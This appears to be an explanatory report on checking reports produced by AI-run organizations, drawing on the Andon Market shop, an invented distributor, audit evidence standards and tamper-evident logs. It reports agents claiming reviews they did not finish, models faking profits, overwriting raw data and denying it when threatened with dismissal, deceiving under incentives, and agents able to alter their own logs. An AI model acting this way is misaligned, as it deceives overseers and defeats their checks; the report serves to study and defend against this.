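# Independent verification of reports produced by AI-run organizations

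## What is an AI-run organization, and why is its own report not enough?

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or unit in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions and write most of the records and reports. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions, such as ordering goods, paying invoices or writing to suppliers, to achieve a goal. The owner, board, ministry or regulator the organization answers to sees little of this daily work and learns about it mainly from reports written by the agents that did it. Independent verification means comparing such a report with evidence the agents do not control, for example by counting the stock or asking the bank.

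In law and economics, a principal is a person on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes the legal definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard American statement of the common law. It says an agency relationship arises when the principal agrees to let the agent act for them and under their control, and the agent accepts the role. Economists study the information gap in this relationship, since the agent usually knows more about its own conduct than the principal does. Kolt finds the same gap between people and AI agents. He doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on software that acts very fast, at great scale and for reasons nobody can read. In this report, "principal" means any person or body to whom an organization reports, whether or not a court would treat the software as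 an agent.

The AI industry has announced that it aims to build whole organizations of this kind, and small versions are already doing business. OpenAI has divided the development of AI into five stages, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the fifth as systems that "can function as entire entities".

### Andon Market

One AI-run organization is a shop in the Cow Hollow district of San Francisco. It opened on 10 April 2026, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents handle real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna picked the stock,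 set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

Luna's reach over the records is just as wide. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) lists banking, email, bookkeeping, security cameras, purchasing, pricing and staff rotas among the things Luna runs. Luna's own blog post, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, adds inventory and sales data. Customers also call Luna from a tablet in the shop to complete a purchase, as SFist described. Anyone reconstructing a day's trading from the order, the stock entry, the sale, the bank entry and the shop-floor video would find Luna involved at every step.

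The human owners have kept many responsibilities. People at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits. The lab employs the staff, with guaranteed pay, so nobody at the shop legally works for Luna. Moneywise reports that the lab's team still approves significant purchases. However, according to World Journal's *全美首家AI設計經營商店金山開業 只招2名人類員工協助*, the lab's co-founder Lukas Petersson told NBC News that Luna had full financial autonomy below the $100,000 cap. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) explains that a monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when the agent breaks a rule. The lab's staff can then step in through Slack, a workplace chat program, and etailment reports that they have done so several times over labour law.

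The shop is therefore a borderline case. Its first dismissal does not fit Petersson's claim, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that AI agents now run real businesses without a single human decision-maker. A worker at Andon Market had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab had told it to search its memory for its own attendance policy. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. But Luna makes the routine decisions and keeps the books, which is enough to create the reporting problem. Lichtenberg also reports that each of the company's shops and cafés has a lead agent that directs sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. The lead agent may therefore itself depend on information from other programs.

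### A distributor with 2,000 pallets

The owners of Andon Market can walk in and look at the shelves. From here on, the example is an invented company whose owners cannot easily do this. AI agents run the company, which distributes household goods. One agent buys, another directs the warehouses, a third handles orders and a fourth keeps the books, while people drive the forklifts and lorries on the agents' instructions. The agents send the board a monthly report. It lists 2,000 pallets in four warehouses with a book value of $20 million, $5 million at a bank, and 10,000 orders for the month.

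The board is the principal. Here, a report is any statement that an organization makes to its principal about its own condition or conduct, from the annual accounts to a single line in a log. Ground truth is the actual state of affairs, such as the pallets on the racks, the money in the account, and the boxes that reached customers. A misstatement is a difference between the report and the ground truth, whether accidental or deliberate. If only 1,900 pallets are on the racks, then at an average of $10,000 a pallet, the report overstates the stock by $1 million. Leaving something out of a report, such as an unpaid debt, can also be a misstatement.

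Evidence is independent if the reporting organization could not have produced or altered it without someone noticing. A balance confirmation that the bank sends directly to the board is independent, but a bank statement that the bookkeeping agent downloaded and forwarded is not, because the agent could have altered it. This is true even if the agent is honest and both documents show the same $5 million balance.

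Verification checks whether an organization's reports are true. Boards also want other things from a company, such as wise decisions and clear reasons for them, but those are separate matters. Luna asked $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it did not need on sale. This may be poor shopkeeping, but a price file that shows $48 and a stock list that shows 999 covers are true. A well-managed distributor, on the other hand, could send its board false figures every month. Checking a report also doesn't require understanding the agent's reasoning, since a person can count pallets without knowing why the agent bought them. Forecasts are outside the scope of verification too, because nobody can inspect the future yet. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* gives an example in Luna's prediction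 that it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

### Why closer reading does not settle it

A board that doubts the 2,000 pallets can ask for the list of pallets, the delivery notes, the purchase invoices and the log of warehouse movements, but at the distributor, agents wrote or filed all of these. Suppose 200 of the pallets do not exist and an agent wants to hide this. It can make up a list with 2,000 lines and delivery records to match, then hand over the same file that an honest agent with 2,000 real pallets would. The board therefore cannot tell from the file whether all the pallets exist.

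Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this file if the report is true ÷ chance of this file if it is false)

If the agent would have produced the same file either way, the fraction equals 1, and a board that began at 9 to 1 in favour of the report is still at 9 to 1 after a week with the invoices. Suppose an outsider then counts the racks, and such a count comes to 2,000 in 95 cases out of 100 when the pallets are there and in 5 cases out of 100 when some are missing. The fraction is then 19, and a count of 2,000 moves the odds to 171 to 1. These numbers are made up, but the two kinds of evidence do differ, because the agents could choose what went into the file but had no control over what the counter found.

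A careful reader can sometimes show that a report is false or incomplete just by reading it, but it is much harder to show that it is true. Careless authors contradict themselves, and a delivery note dated before the order it fulfils is a reason to worry.

For example, etailment reported that after about five months, Andon Market had a little over $60,000 of its $100,000 budget left. It had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about $20,000, which Andon Labs has to pay to Anthropic. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months. If the takings went back into the budget, the shop has spent about $60,000 from it. Rent and AI costs alone would account for $57,500, leaving $2,500 for stock, furniture, the mural and everything else. That is hard to believe, so Andon Labs presumably pays some of these bills from other money, and the shop has probably used more cash than the fall in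 its budget suggests. Finding out how much more would require records from the bank, the landlord and Anthropic.

Asking the organization to explain itself has the same problem. Soon after the shop opened, a user of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, asked for logs that would separate human decisions from AI decisions. Luna replied in its blog post that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and gave a few examples. This may well be accurate, but the user had asked for evidence, and the reply was another report by Luna itself.

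An AI agent may have a motive to mislead, even if it doesn't dislike work as most people do. Hadfield and Koh note that designers can, at least ostensibly, set an agent's rewards so that it never shirks, which would make monitoring unnecessary. But they also explain that designers cannot specify rewards completely, any more than lawyers can write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what an agent is really optimizing. Even an agent with perfect motives would sometimes miscount.

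Ordinary companies have this problem too, because their managers write the reports by which owners judge them. Auditing exists for that reason, and most of the methods for checking AI-run organizations come from it. But AI-run organizations may lack a safeguard that human companies get with almost no effort. In a human company, the storekeeper, the buyer and the bookkeeper are usually different people, so a false stock figure requires several of them to cooperate or overlook something. When one model, or several copies of it, does all three jobs, the second and third records may add very little to the first. Video of the shop floor would be a natural check on a stock list, but at Andon Market the same agent runs the cameras and keeps the books, so the footage isn't independent if the agent can also decide which of it to keep.

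Andon Labs's main protection is the information it can see without relying on Luna's summaries. Conversation logs show that Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy. News Anyway reports that in July an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna logged this as "no issue". An owner with only Luna's log would have had no reason to ask about that morning.

### Three causes of a false report

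False reports have at least three different causes, and the choice of check depends on them.

The simplest is honest error, in which the agent reports what its information shows, but the information or the reasoning is wrong. Say the distributor's warehouse agent moves 40 pallets from one site to another and books the arrival but forgets the departure. The recorded stock is now $400,000 too high. Because the agent isn't trying to hide anything, the mismatch between arrivals and departures stays in the records, and someone who repeats the calculation from the agents' files will find it.

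An agent may also claim work that it did not do. Suppose it reports that staff scanned every pallet in all four warehouses on the last day of the month, but it arranged scans in only three and copied last month's figure for the fourth. If nothing has gone missing from the fourth warehouse, an outside count will match the copied figure and the board will be satisfied, although the scan never took place. The agent may then skip the scan again next month, when pallets are missing. To catch this, the checker needs evidence of the work itself, such as scanner readings or door records that someone other than the agent keeps.

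In deliberate falsification, the agent has the correct figure, or knows that it has none, and reports something else in order to be believed. (This definition requires no theory of machine minds, only that the agent's output contradicts the information it holds and serves to mislead.) For example, an agent under pressure to meet a profit target might enter 200 nonexistent pallets, worth $2 million, and write delivery notes and invoices to match. Repeating the calculation would then give exactly $20 million, and comparing the records with each other would reveal no mismatch, because the agent made them agree. The checker would have to go to the racks or ask the supplier directly. Unlike with a mistake, the agent may also adapt to the checker by booking the false pallets in a warehouse it predicts the inspectors won't visit.

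A method designed to catch fraud can in turn miss a simple error. If a faulty formula values each of 2,000 pallets $300 too high, the stock is overstated by $600,000. A surprise visit to all four warehouses would miss the error because every pallet would be where it should be.

It is often hard to tell from outside which cause was at work. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 journalists at Fortune send requests to another of its agents, Vendo, which was to buy supplies for the event. Lichtenberg reports that when dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as procured when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Vendo may have confused one order with another, or it may have ticked off purchases it had not made; the notes would look the same. The goods arrived in time, so a check of the deliveries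 would not have revealed the false notes. Luna has also made false statements, including a claim that it had ordered tea that the shop does not sell. A principal deciding which checks to pay for first needs some idea of how common each cause is.

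## How often do AI agents misreport their own work?

Researchers have good figures on how often agents claim work they did not do, which is one cause of false reports. Leading models of 2026 did this often in demanding file reviews. The evidence on deliberate falsification comes from staged situations, which show what can lead an agent to falsify a report but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

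### Claims of work not done

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a test that gives AI agents folders of files to review and compares what each agent says it read with a recording of what it opened. In one of the five tasks, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, and in another it turns 519 documents about a software team's backlog into a planning brief. The other three are code reviews: a security audit, a check of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The tools worked, and each folder was small enough for the eight proprietary models to take in whole, so those agents could have read everything.

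The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file. The line could come from opening the file, from a search, or from a sub-agent that the main agent had sent to read the file. Seeing the file's name was not enough. The rule is generous because even a long file counts as touched after the agent sees one such line.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. The instructions had asked them to explain how they scoped their review, but in 409 of these incomplete runs the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 213 it did not mention the files it had skipped. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

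In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions can be harder to spot than false claims. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but an agent can compile a program without reading it, and this one had not opened 85 of the files.

Someone who receives such a report doesn't know whether the run was complete, so they need to know how often a report that mentions no gap comes from an incomplete run. On these tasks, excluding the 152 reports that admitted a gap leaves 988 that mentioned none. Of those, 622 (63%) came from agents that had not touched every file.

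The measure doesn't require judging the agent's intent or the quality of its review. It compares the files the agent reported reading with the files the recording shows it accessed. If the two conflict, the report is wrong, whether the agent lost track, guessed or meant to mislead.

A program worked out which files each agent had touched, but an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the reports on incomplete runs as admissions, omissions or false claims. It judged each of these runs eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91% of them. Most of the variation was between omission and false claim, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. However, repetition can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, which is a general weakness of using AI systems to check AI systems.

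The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a disabled fraud alarm, to see whether the unread files mattered:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

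Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The misses came mainly from lines the agents hadn't seen, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to find it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The 1.8-fold ratio also combines very different tasks. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the errors are hard to find. But people who read an admission know that someone still has to finish the review.

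Agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects, so reading a file does not guarantee that an agent has checked it. In some runs, a model asked to sign off on a single faulty proof restated the bad step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A log of opened files would not show that this claim was false.

These rates don't apply to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and scattered the evidence across them because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, where inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. The share of all sessions with a false report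 could be much lower, because this figure counts only misaligned episodes.

AI companies now look for the same fault in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards of its Claude 5 models (a system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model). OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI had tried to train out this behaviour by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench.

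### Faked profits and the effect of incentives

An agent that skips files may be careless, but carelessness is a much less likely explanation for what Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Survive at All Costs*. They made a language model the financial manager of a simulated company. The model read the raw financial files, calculated each year's revenue and expenses, and reported the result to the board. Its instructions warned that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal, and the researchers made clear that it worked autonomously and that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit in 2020 and 2021 and a loss in each of the next three years.

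Four models each went through the five years five times. All 40 reports on the profitable years were correct. Of the 60 reports on the loss-making years, 31 showed a false profit, with rates ranging from 0 to 80% of runs depending on the model and the year. In 23 cases, the model also overwrote the raw data. A board that asked for the underlying files would then have received altered evidence, which is one reason to keep logs where the agents cannot reach them. When asked about the changes, three of the four models denied ever modifying the data, even after the researchers pointed to the evidence.

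The samples are tiny. Two fakes in five runs is a rate of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. The models date from 2025, and the threat of dismissal was only a line in a prompt, which a model might treat as fiction. The threat also applied in both good and bad years, so comparing them can't separate its effect from that of the losses. Still, the models got the sums right in the profitable years, so inability to do the arithmetic is unlikely to explain the false profits. The result also suggests that accurate reports in good years should give a board little reassurance, because the agent had no bad news to hide.

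*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, on a much larger scale. It used 1,532 tasks in two versions, identical except that one included an inducement to deceive, so the difference in results measures the effect of the inducement. The inducement could be pressure (such as a deadline with a penalty), an incentive (such as a better ranking), an opportunity (such as a system that accepts the agent's claims without checking them) or a conflict between goals. In some tasks a tool fails with a clear error message, and an agent that reports success anyway counts as deceptive.

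The inducements raised the average deception rate from about 10% to 51% on tasks where agents use tools and report the results, and from 31% to 87% on long projects where the facts change partway through. Grok 4.5's rate on the long projects rose from 3% to more than 99%, so a model that reports honestly under neutral conditions may not do so once it has something to gain.

In the tool tasks, incentives produced the highest rate of deception for eight of the nine models, while pressure produced the lowest for seven. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another, deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They tested this combination on only one model and in one order. They suspect that the model detects heavy-handed manipulation and refuses to go along with it. An ordinary profit target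 might not trigger the same caution.

The average rate of deception with inducements was lowest in coding tasks, at 37%. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be because automatic tests expose false claims about code. That can't be the full explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 deceived more often in coding than in the tool tasks. An AI judge classified the answers here too, and it agreed with human volunteers on 97% of a sample of 100. Because the researchers chose the inducements to tempt the models, the rates measure susceptibility, not how often an agent in an office will lie.

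### Real numbers in the wrong place

A false figure in a report can also be a real figure with the wrong label. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found many mislabelled figures in research papers by AI agents. The papers come from a public benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each ran experiments on 15 open research problems and wrote up the results. The benchmark's AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the agents invented their data.

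The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 papers and looked for the source of each in the agents' files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results. Of the remaining 211 numbers, 158 matched the result the paper described, 47 came from the wrong source and 6 did not appear in the files. One agent took 1.57 seconds from a timing log and reported it as an overhead multiplier of 1.57. Others reported a standard deviation as an error rate, or credited a new method with the score of the method it was meant to improve on.

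These counts don't give an error rate, because the researchers oversampled numbers that their software could trace. But after they corrected for this, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were real numbers in the wrong place. Even the six missing numbers may not be inventions, since an agent can calculate a figure without saving it. The pass rate of 21 in 135 is also uncertain, because a second AI judge passed 12 papers in a sample of 30, while the first had passed only 6 of them.

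Mislabelled numbers are easy to overlook. Suppose the distributor's bookkeeping agent reports February's total of 10,000 orders as March's. A board that searches the company's files for "10,000" will find it and may be satisfied. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this kind of search on the papers, it accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. They did better with a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the data files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct.

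However, the program certified only about a quarter of the results, and most of the numbers it didn't certify were also correct, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that a number is wrong. The program also relies on the agent's own files. If an agent had faked a profit and overwritten the raw data to match, as the models did for Lu and colleagues, the program could certify it.

### From single agents to whole companies

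Evidence from real businesses is much thinner. At Andon Market, Luna made false statements about more than the tea order. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions in San Francisco* (2026) lists false claims about signing leases; people at Andon Labs had signed the shop's lease. This incident database entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports, which the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, does not treat as its official view. RetailWire reports that Luna did not tell job applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said that telling them would confuse candidates and put good ones off, so this omission, at least, was deliberate. These anecdotes show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but calculating a rate would also require a count of Luna's true statements.

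A company also consists of many agents, so its reports may be better or worse than a single agent's. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 further reviews with six of their models, telling the agents to use sub-agents in half of them and forbidding it in the other half. With sub-agents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all reviews. But teams that missed files were less likely to report it, and the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The Claude models accounted for most of this rise, as the GPT models were already close to 100%. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on a sub-agent's claims without verifying them, which is one way a team's report can fail to mention missed files.

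A monthly report to a board combines far more work than one file review. Suppose the distributor's report draws on 20 pieces of agent work, each with a 5% chance of containing a false claim. If the errors are independent, about 64% of monthly reports will contain at least one false claim. If all 20 pieces come from copies of the same model, the errors may cluster, so that fewer reports contain false claims but those that do contain more of them. The rate could also be lower if other agents catch some of the errors when they reconcile the accounts, or higher if a lead agent with a profit target adds false figures.

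None of these experiments followed a company of agents through months of trading, so a board can't tell from them which of these patterns to expect. The rates are also based on numbers of runs and statements rather than amounts of money, so a wrong order date and $2 million of nonexistent stock would each count as one false statement. The board can't use these rates to estimate how many of its 2,000 pallets are missing, but they are reason enough to ask for the scanner readings when an agent reports that staff scanned every pallet.

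## Which kinds of evidence deserve more trust?

A scanner reading is better evidence of a scan than an agent's statement that it happened, unless the agent can also write to the scanner's records. Auditors face similar choices in every company, and their professional standards contain a ranking of evidence to guide them. Many countries use International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500 or a national version of it, such as *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 1105* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

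### The auditors' ranking

Both standards compare kinds of evidence in pairs. Together the comparisons give a rough order, from most to least trustworthy: what auditors see for themselves, information from outside parties, internal records under good controls, and answers from the company's own people.

Direct observation ranks high because fewer people can get the figure wrong, or change it, before it reaches the auditor. An inspector who counts the distributor's 2,000 pallets doesn't have to rely on the warehouse agent's count. But both standards note that an observation covers only the moment it takes place, and that people may work differently when watched. For example, staff who scan every pallet in front of an auditor may skip a warehouse the following month.

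A reply from the bank is better evidence of the $5 million than the distributor's own ledger, because the bank normally gains nothing by overstating the balance and the distributor's agents can't edit the bank's books. However, an outsider's reply deserves more trust only if the outsider knows the answer. AS 1105 gives the higher rank only to a "knowledgeable source", and ISA 500 lists an uninformed outsider among its exceptions. A reply is also less reliable if the distributor can influence the outsider. A small supplier that sells mostly to the distributor might confirm whatever figure the buying agent suggests. Neither standard ranks a count above a bank's reply, and fraudsters have defeated counts with staged inspections and bank replies with forged confirmations.

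Internal records deserve more trust when the company has effective controls over them. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as requiring a second employee to approve every stock correction, so that a false entry has to get past two people. Under both standards, original documents are also considered more reliable than copies, because someone may have changed the content while copying it. ISA 500 adds that written evidence is more reliable than spoken evidence. For example, notes written during a meeting are more reliable than someone's later recollection of it.

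Neither standard accepts inquiry, the auditors' term for asking questions, as sufficient on its own. Under ISA 500, an answer may reveal a misstatement, but it ordinarily can't show that there is none. If a report says a warehouse is full, a manager who admits that it is half empty has given the auditor useful evidence, but one who insists that it is full has only repeated the report. A refusal to answer also counts as evidence.

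Many documents come from outsiders but reach the auditor through the company, like the bank statement that the distributor's bookkeeping agent downloaded and forwarded. When such a document is electronic, a new PCAOB (2025) rule requires auditors to find out where it came from and how the company handled it. They must then test whether the company modified it, or test the company's controls over receiving and storing it. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor checking a bank balance may find it easier to ask the bank directly.

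Under AS 1105, auditors also cannot compensate for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. If one agent wrote 200 delivery notes, the last 199 add little to the first, because an agent that would invent one could invent them all. A single delivery record from the haulage company could be better evidence than all 200 notes.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, is revising ISA 500. Under the draft, auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information using attributes such as authenticity and absence of bias, according to a summary by the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). They now have to "consider" reliability. The draft, the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), is open for comment until 15 December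 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for a final text.

### What a count of pallets leaves open

Evidence can be reliable and still have no bearing on the question. A careful count shows that 2,000 pallets are on the racks, but not who owns them or what they are worth. A supplier may own 300 of them and be storing them there until they sell, and another 50 may hold air fryers that nobody will buy. According to ISA 500, inspecting physical assets can show that they exist, but not necessarily the company's rights to them or their value.

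Auditors break a report into separate claims and look for evidence on each. The two that matter for almost any report are existence, meaning that the listed items are real, and completeness, meaning that nothing that should be listed is missing. Auditors test existence by picking items in the report and looking for evidence of them, and they test completeness by starting from the evidence and checking that the report includes what it should.

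Suppose the distributor's stock list shows 2,000 pallets, but 100 of them don't exist, while the racks hold 100 pallets of damaged returns that no agent entered. An inspector who only counts pallets will get 2,000, as reported. She has to pick lines from the list and look for the pallets to test existence, and pick pallets from the racks and look for them on the list to test completeness. If she always starts from the list, she'll never find the damaged returns, even if she checks all 2,000 lines.

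The usual worry with debts is that the company has left some out. ISA 500 gives the example of unpaid supplier bills. Checking the bills on the company's list can show that the total is too high, but it isn't a relevant test of whether the total is too low. To find missing bills, the auditor can look at payments made after the end of the period, suppliers' own statements, or records of deliveries that match no bill.

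At the distributor, agents file the delivery records, so the suppliers and the bank are the best places to start. The board shouldn't write only to the suppliers that the agents name, since an agent hiding a debt could leave out the supplier who is owed the money. The bank's record of last year's payments would provide another list of suppliers, but it would omit any new supplier that the company has never paid.

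### When agents write the internal records

Some steps in the auditors' ranking assume things about human offices that may not be true of an AI-run organization. Documents are more reliable than speech partly because people write them at the time and would have trouble rewriting them all later. An AI agent can write a year of meeting notes in an afternoon, and its log entries and its answers to questions may both be text from the same model. When the financial manager agents in Lu and colleagues' study faked a profit, they often overwrote the raw data too, so the documents were no more reliable than what the agents said.

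Controls can lose their value in a similar way, for example if a copy of the warehouse agent approves the warehouse agent's stock corrections. The proof of that approval is then also a record written by an agent.

Even automatic logs may be open to change. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes a system for preserving evidence of agents' work, reports that developers usually store traces of an agent's actions in ordinary databases, where an administrator can alter or delete them without detection. In an AI-run organization, the administrator may be an agent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed existing approaches to agent records and found that only two offered any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection.

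Software can record far more of an agent's work than any office records of a clerk's work. Smyth and colleagues used such a recording to catch false claims that a full review had been done, and few offices would have a similar recording of a human reviewer. But this advantage depends on who keeps the recording.

### Who could have changed the record?

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a scale for records of this kind. It grades a record from 0 to 3 according to who could have falsified it without anyone noticing. (They also grade who controls the checker, and how many components the checker shares with the system it checks.)

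| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent |
| 1 | Logs held by the provider that runs the system | The provider, or an operator with access to its machines |
| 2 | Signed logs with an outside witness | The provider, by inventing an entry before the witness receives its fingerprint |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection |

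A grade 2 log relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and it changes if a single character of the data changes. The log combines the fingerprints of all its entries into one and sends it to an outside witness. If an operator later deletes the entry for a failed delivery, the log no longer matches the fingerprint the witness holds.

The provider can still write a false entry and send the witness its fingerprint. At grade 3, the agent runs in a protected part of a processor, and the processor issues a signed statement of exactly which program is running there. The program signs its records with a key tied to that statement, so the provider can't make up records and pass them off as the agent's.

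Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the difference with an imaginary agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and lists the exceptions. If an operator later removes an exception, a checker who has only the provider's logs can't detect the change, even if a regulator appointed the checker. With a witnessed log, the change is certain to show. These conclusions follow from the design of the logs, not from an experiment, and nobody has yet tested the full scale on real audits of agents.

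None of the four faults in their numerical model required grade 3, which is needed only if the provider might invent records before committing them to the log. A board that mainly fears later deletions could therefore settle for grade 2. Grade 2 is also more practical, because Ghanem and Al-Bander consider one of the grade 3 techniques not yet ready for use with the largest models.

A board should also ask what a high grade means on the scale a supplier uses. *Auditable Agents* uses its own scale from 0 to 3 and requires only a digital signature for the top level. The distributor could reach that level by signing its own logs, but Ghanem and Al-Bander would give the same logs at most grade 1 without an outside witness. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, not protection against tampering.

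The grades also don't measure whether a record is true. If the warehouse agent miscounts and writes "2,000 pallets" inside attested hardware, it produces a grade 3 record of a wrong number. The record proves that the agent wrote the figure, which would help settle who made the mistake. It is still an internal record in the auditors' ranking, and the board would still need someone to look at the racks.

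### An unaltered record can be partial

Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example of partial records from a company that sells verification services and had applied their scale to its own work. The company's software had made 4,734 visits to 3,413 public web addresses and stored a fingerprint of what it found. In 74 cases, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most the software would read from a page. The company excluded these readings, along with 8 others that may have been incomplete.

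The fingerprint of each cut-off page covered only the part that the software had read. The fingerprints were correct for that part, and a witness could have certified each one, but if someone had changed only the unread end of a page, its fingerprint would have stayed the same. A higher grade of evidence wouldn't have helped, because nobody had tampered with anything.

The same company found 298 pages whose fingerprints had changed between visits, and 294 of them were the same length as before. A checker who compared only lengths would have missed those 294 changes, just as an inspector who compares only totals would miss the distributor's nonexistent pallets. These figures come from the company's own register, but the company had little reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

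Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to carry a statement of its scope, separate from its grade. The statement covers whether the observation was completed, which population it came from, and what the observer excluded and why. For the distributor, it might state that the count was finished, covered the racks in all four warehouses, and left out 60 pallets in a loading bay because lorries blocked the way. If a record has no such statement, they allow conclusions only about the part observed.

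An agent could also write a false scope statement and leave out a whole warehouse. The board can guard against this by getting the list of warehouses from the landlords or the insurer.

Logs of an agent's actions can also be incomplete, because hashes protect only the entries a log contains. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It guarantees that nobody can alter recorded events unnoticed, but not that every event reaches the recorder.

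So a log can be much more useful for proving misconduct than for ruling it out. One authentic entry may be enough to show that the buying agent placed an unauthorized order. To show that it never placed one, the board needs independent records that would show any such order, such as the suppliers' order books.

### When weaker evidence is better

The ranking is a guide to reliability, but the most reliable evidence isn't always the most relevant. CFO Dive's *How well is the opinion of your company’s performance supported* quotes PCAOB staff guidance that acknowledges this conflict. For example, a count of the 2,000 pallets can't show who owns them. A purchase contract from the agents' files is generally weaker evidence, but it is relevant to ownership, and the board can ask the supplier to confirm it.

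Statements against the speaker's interest are another exception. Some agents on OverclaimBench admitted to leaving files unread. An agent would rarely gain from a false admission of this kind, so the admission deserves much more trust than the same agent's claim to have read everything would.

Age and completeness matter as well. If the inspector counted the pallets in January and the distributor has since shipped half of them, the warehouse agent's log from yesterday is probably a better guide to today's stock, even at grade 1. A complete set of ordinary logs from all four warehouses may be more useful than attested records from only one, at least when the board is looking for honest mistakes rather than fraud.

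Internal records are also better at explaining a mistake. If the warehouse agent forgets to record a departure, an outside count shows only a shortage, which could equally mean theft, while the movement log shows which entry is missing. Inspectors need the agents' records even to check that stock exists, because without the stock list they wouldn't know which pallet should be on which rack.

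## How many items must be checked, and does redoing the work catch deliberate misstatement?

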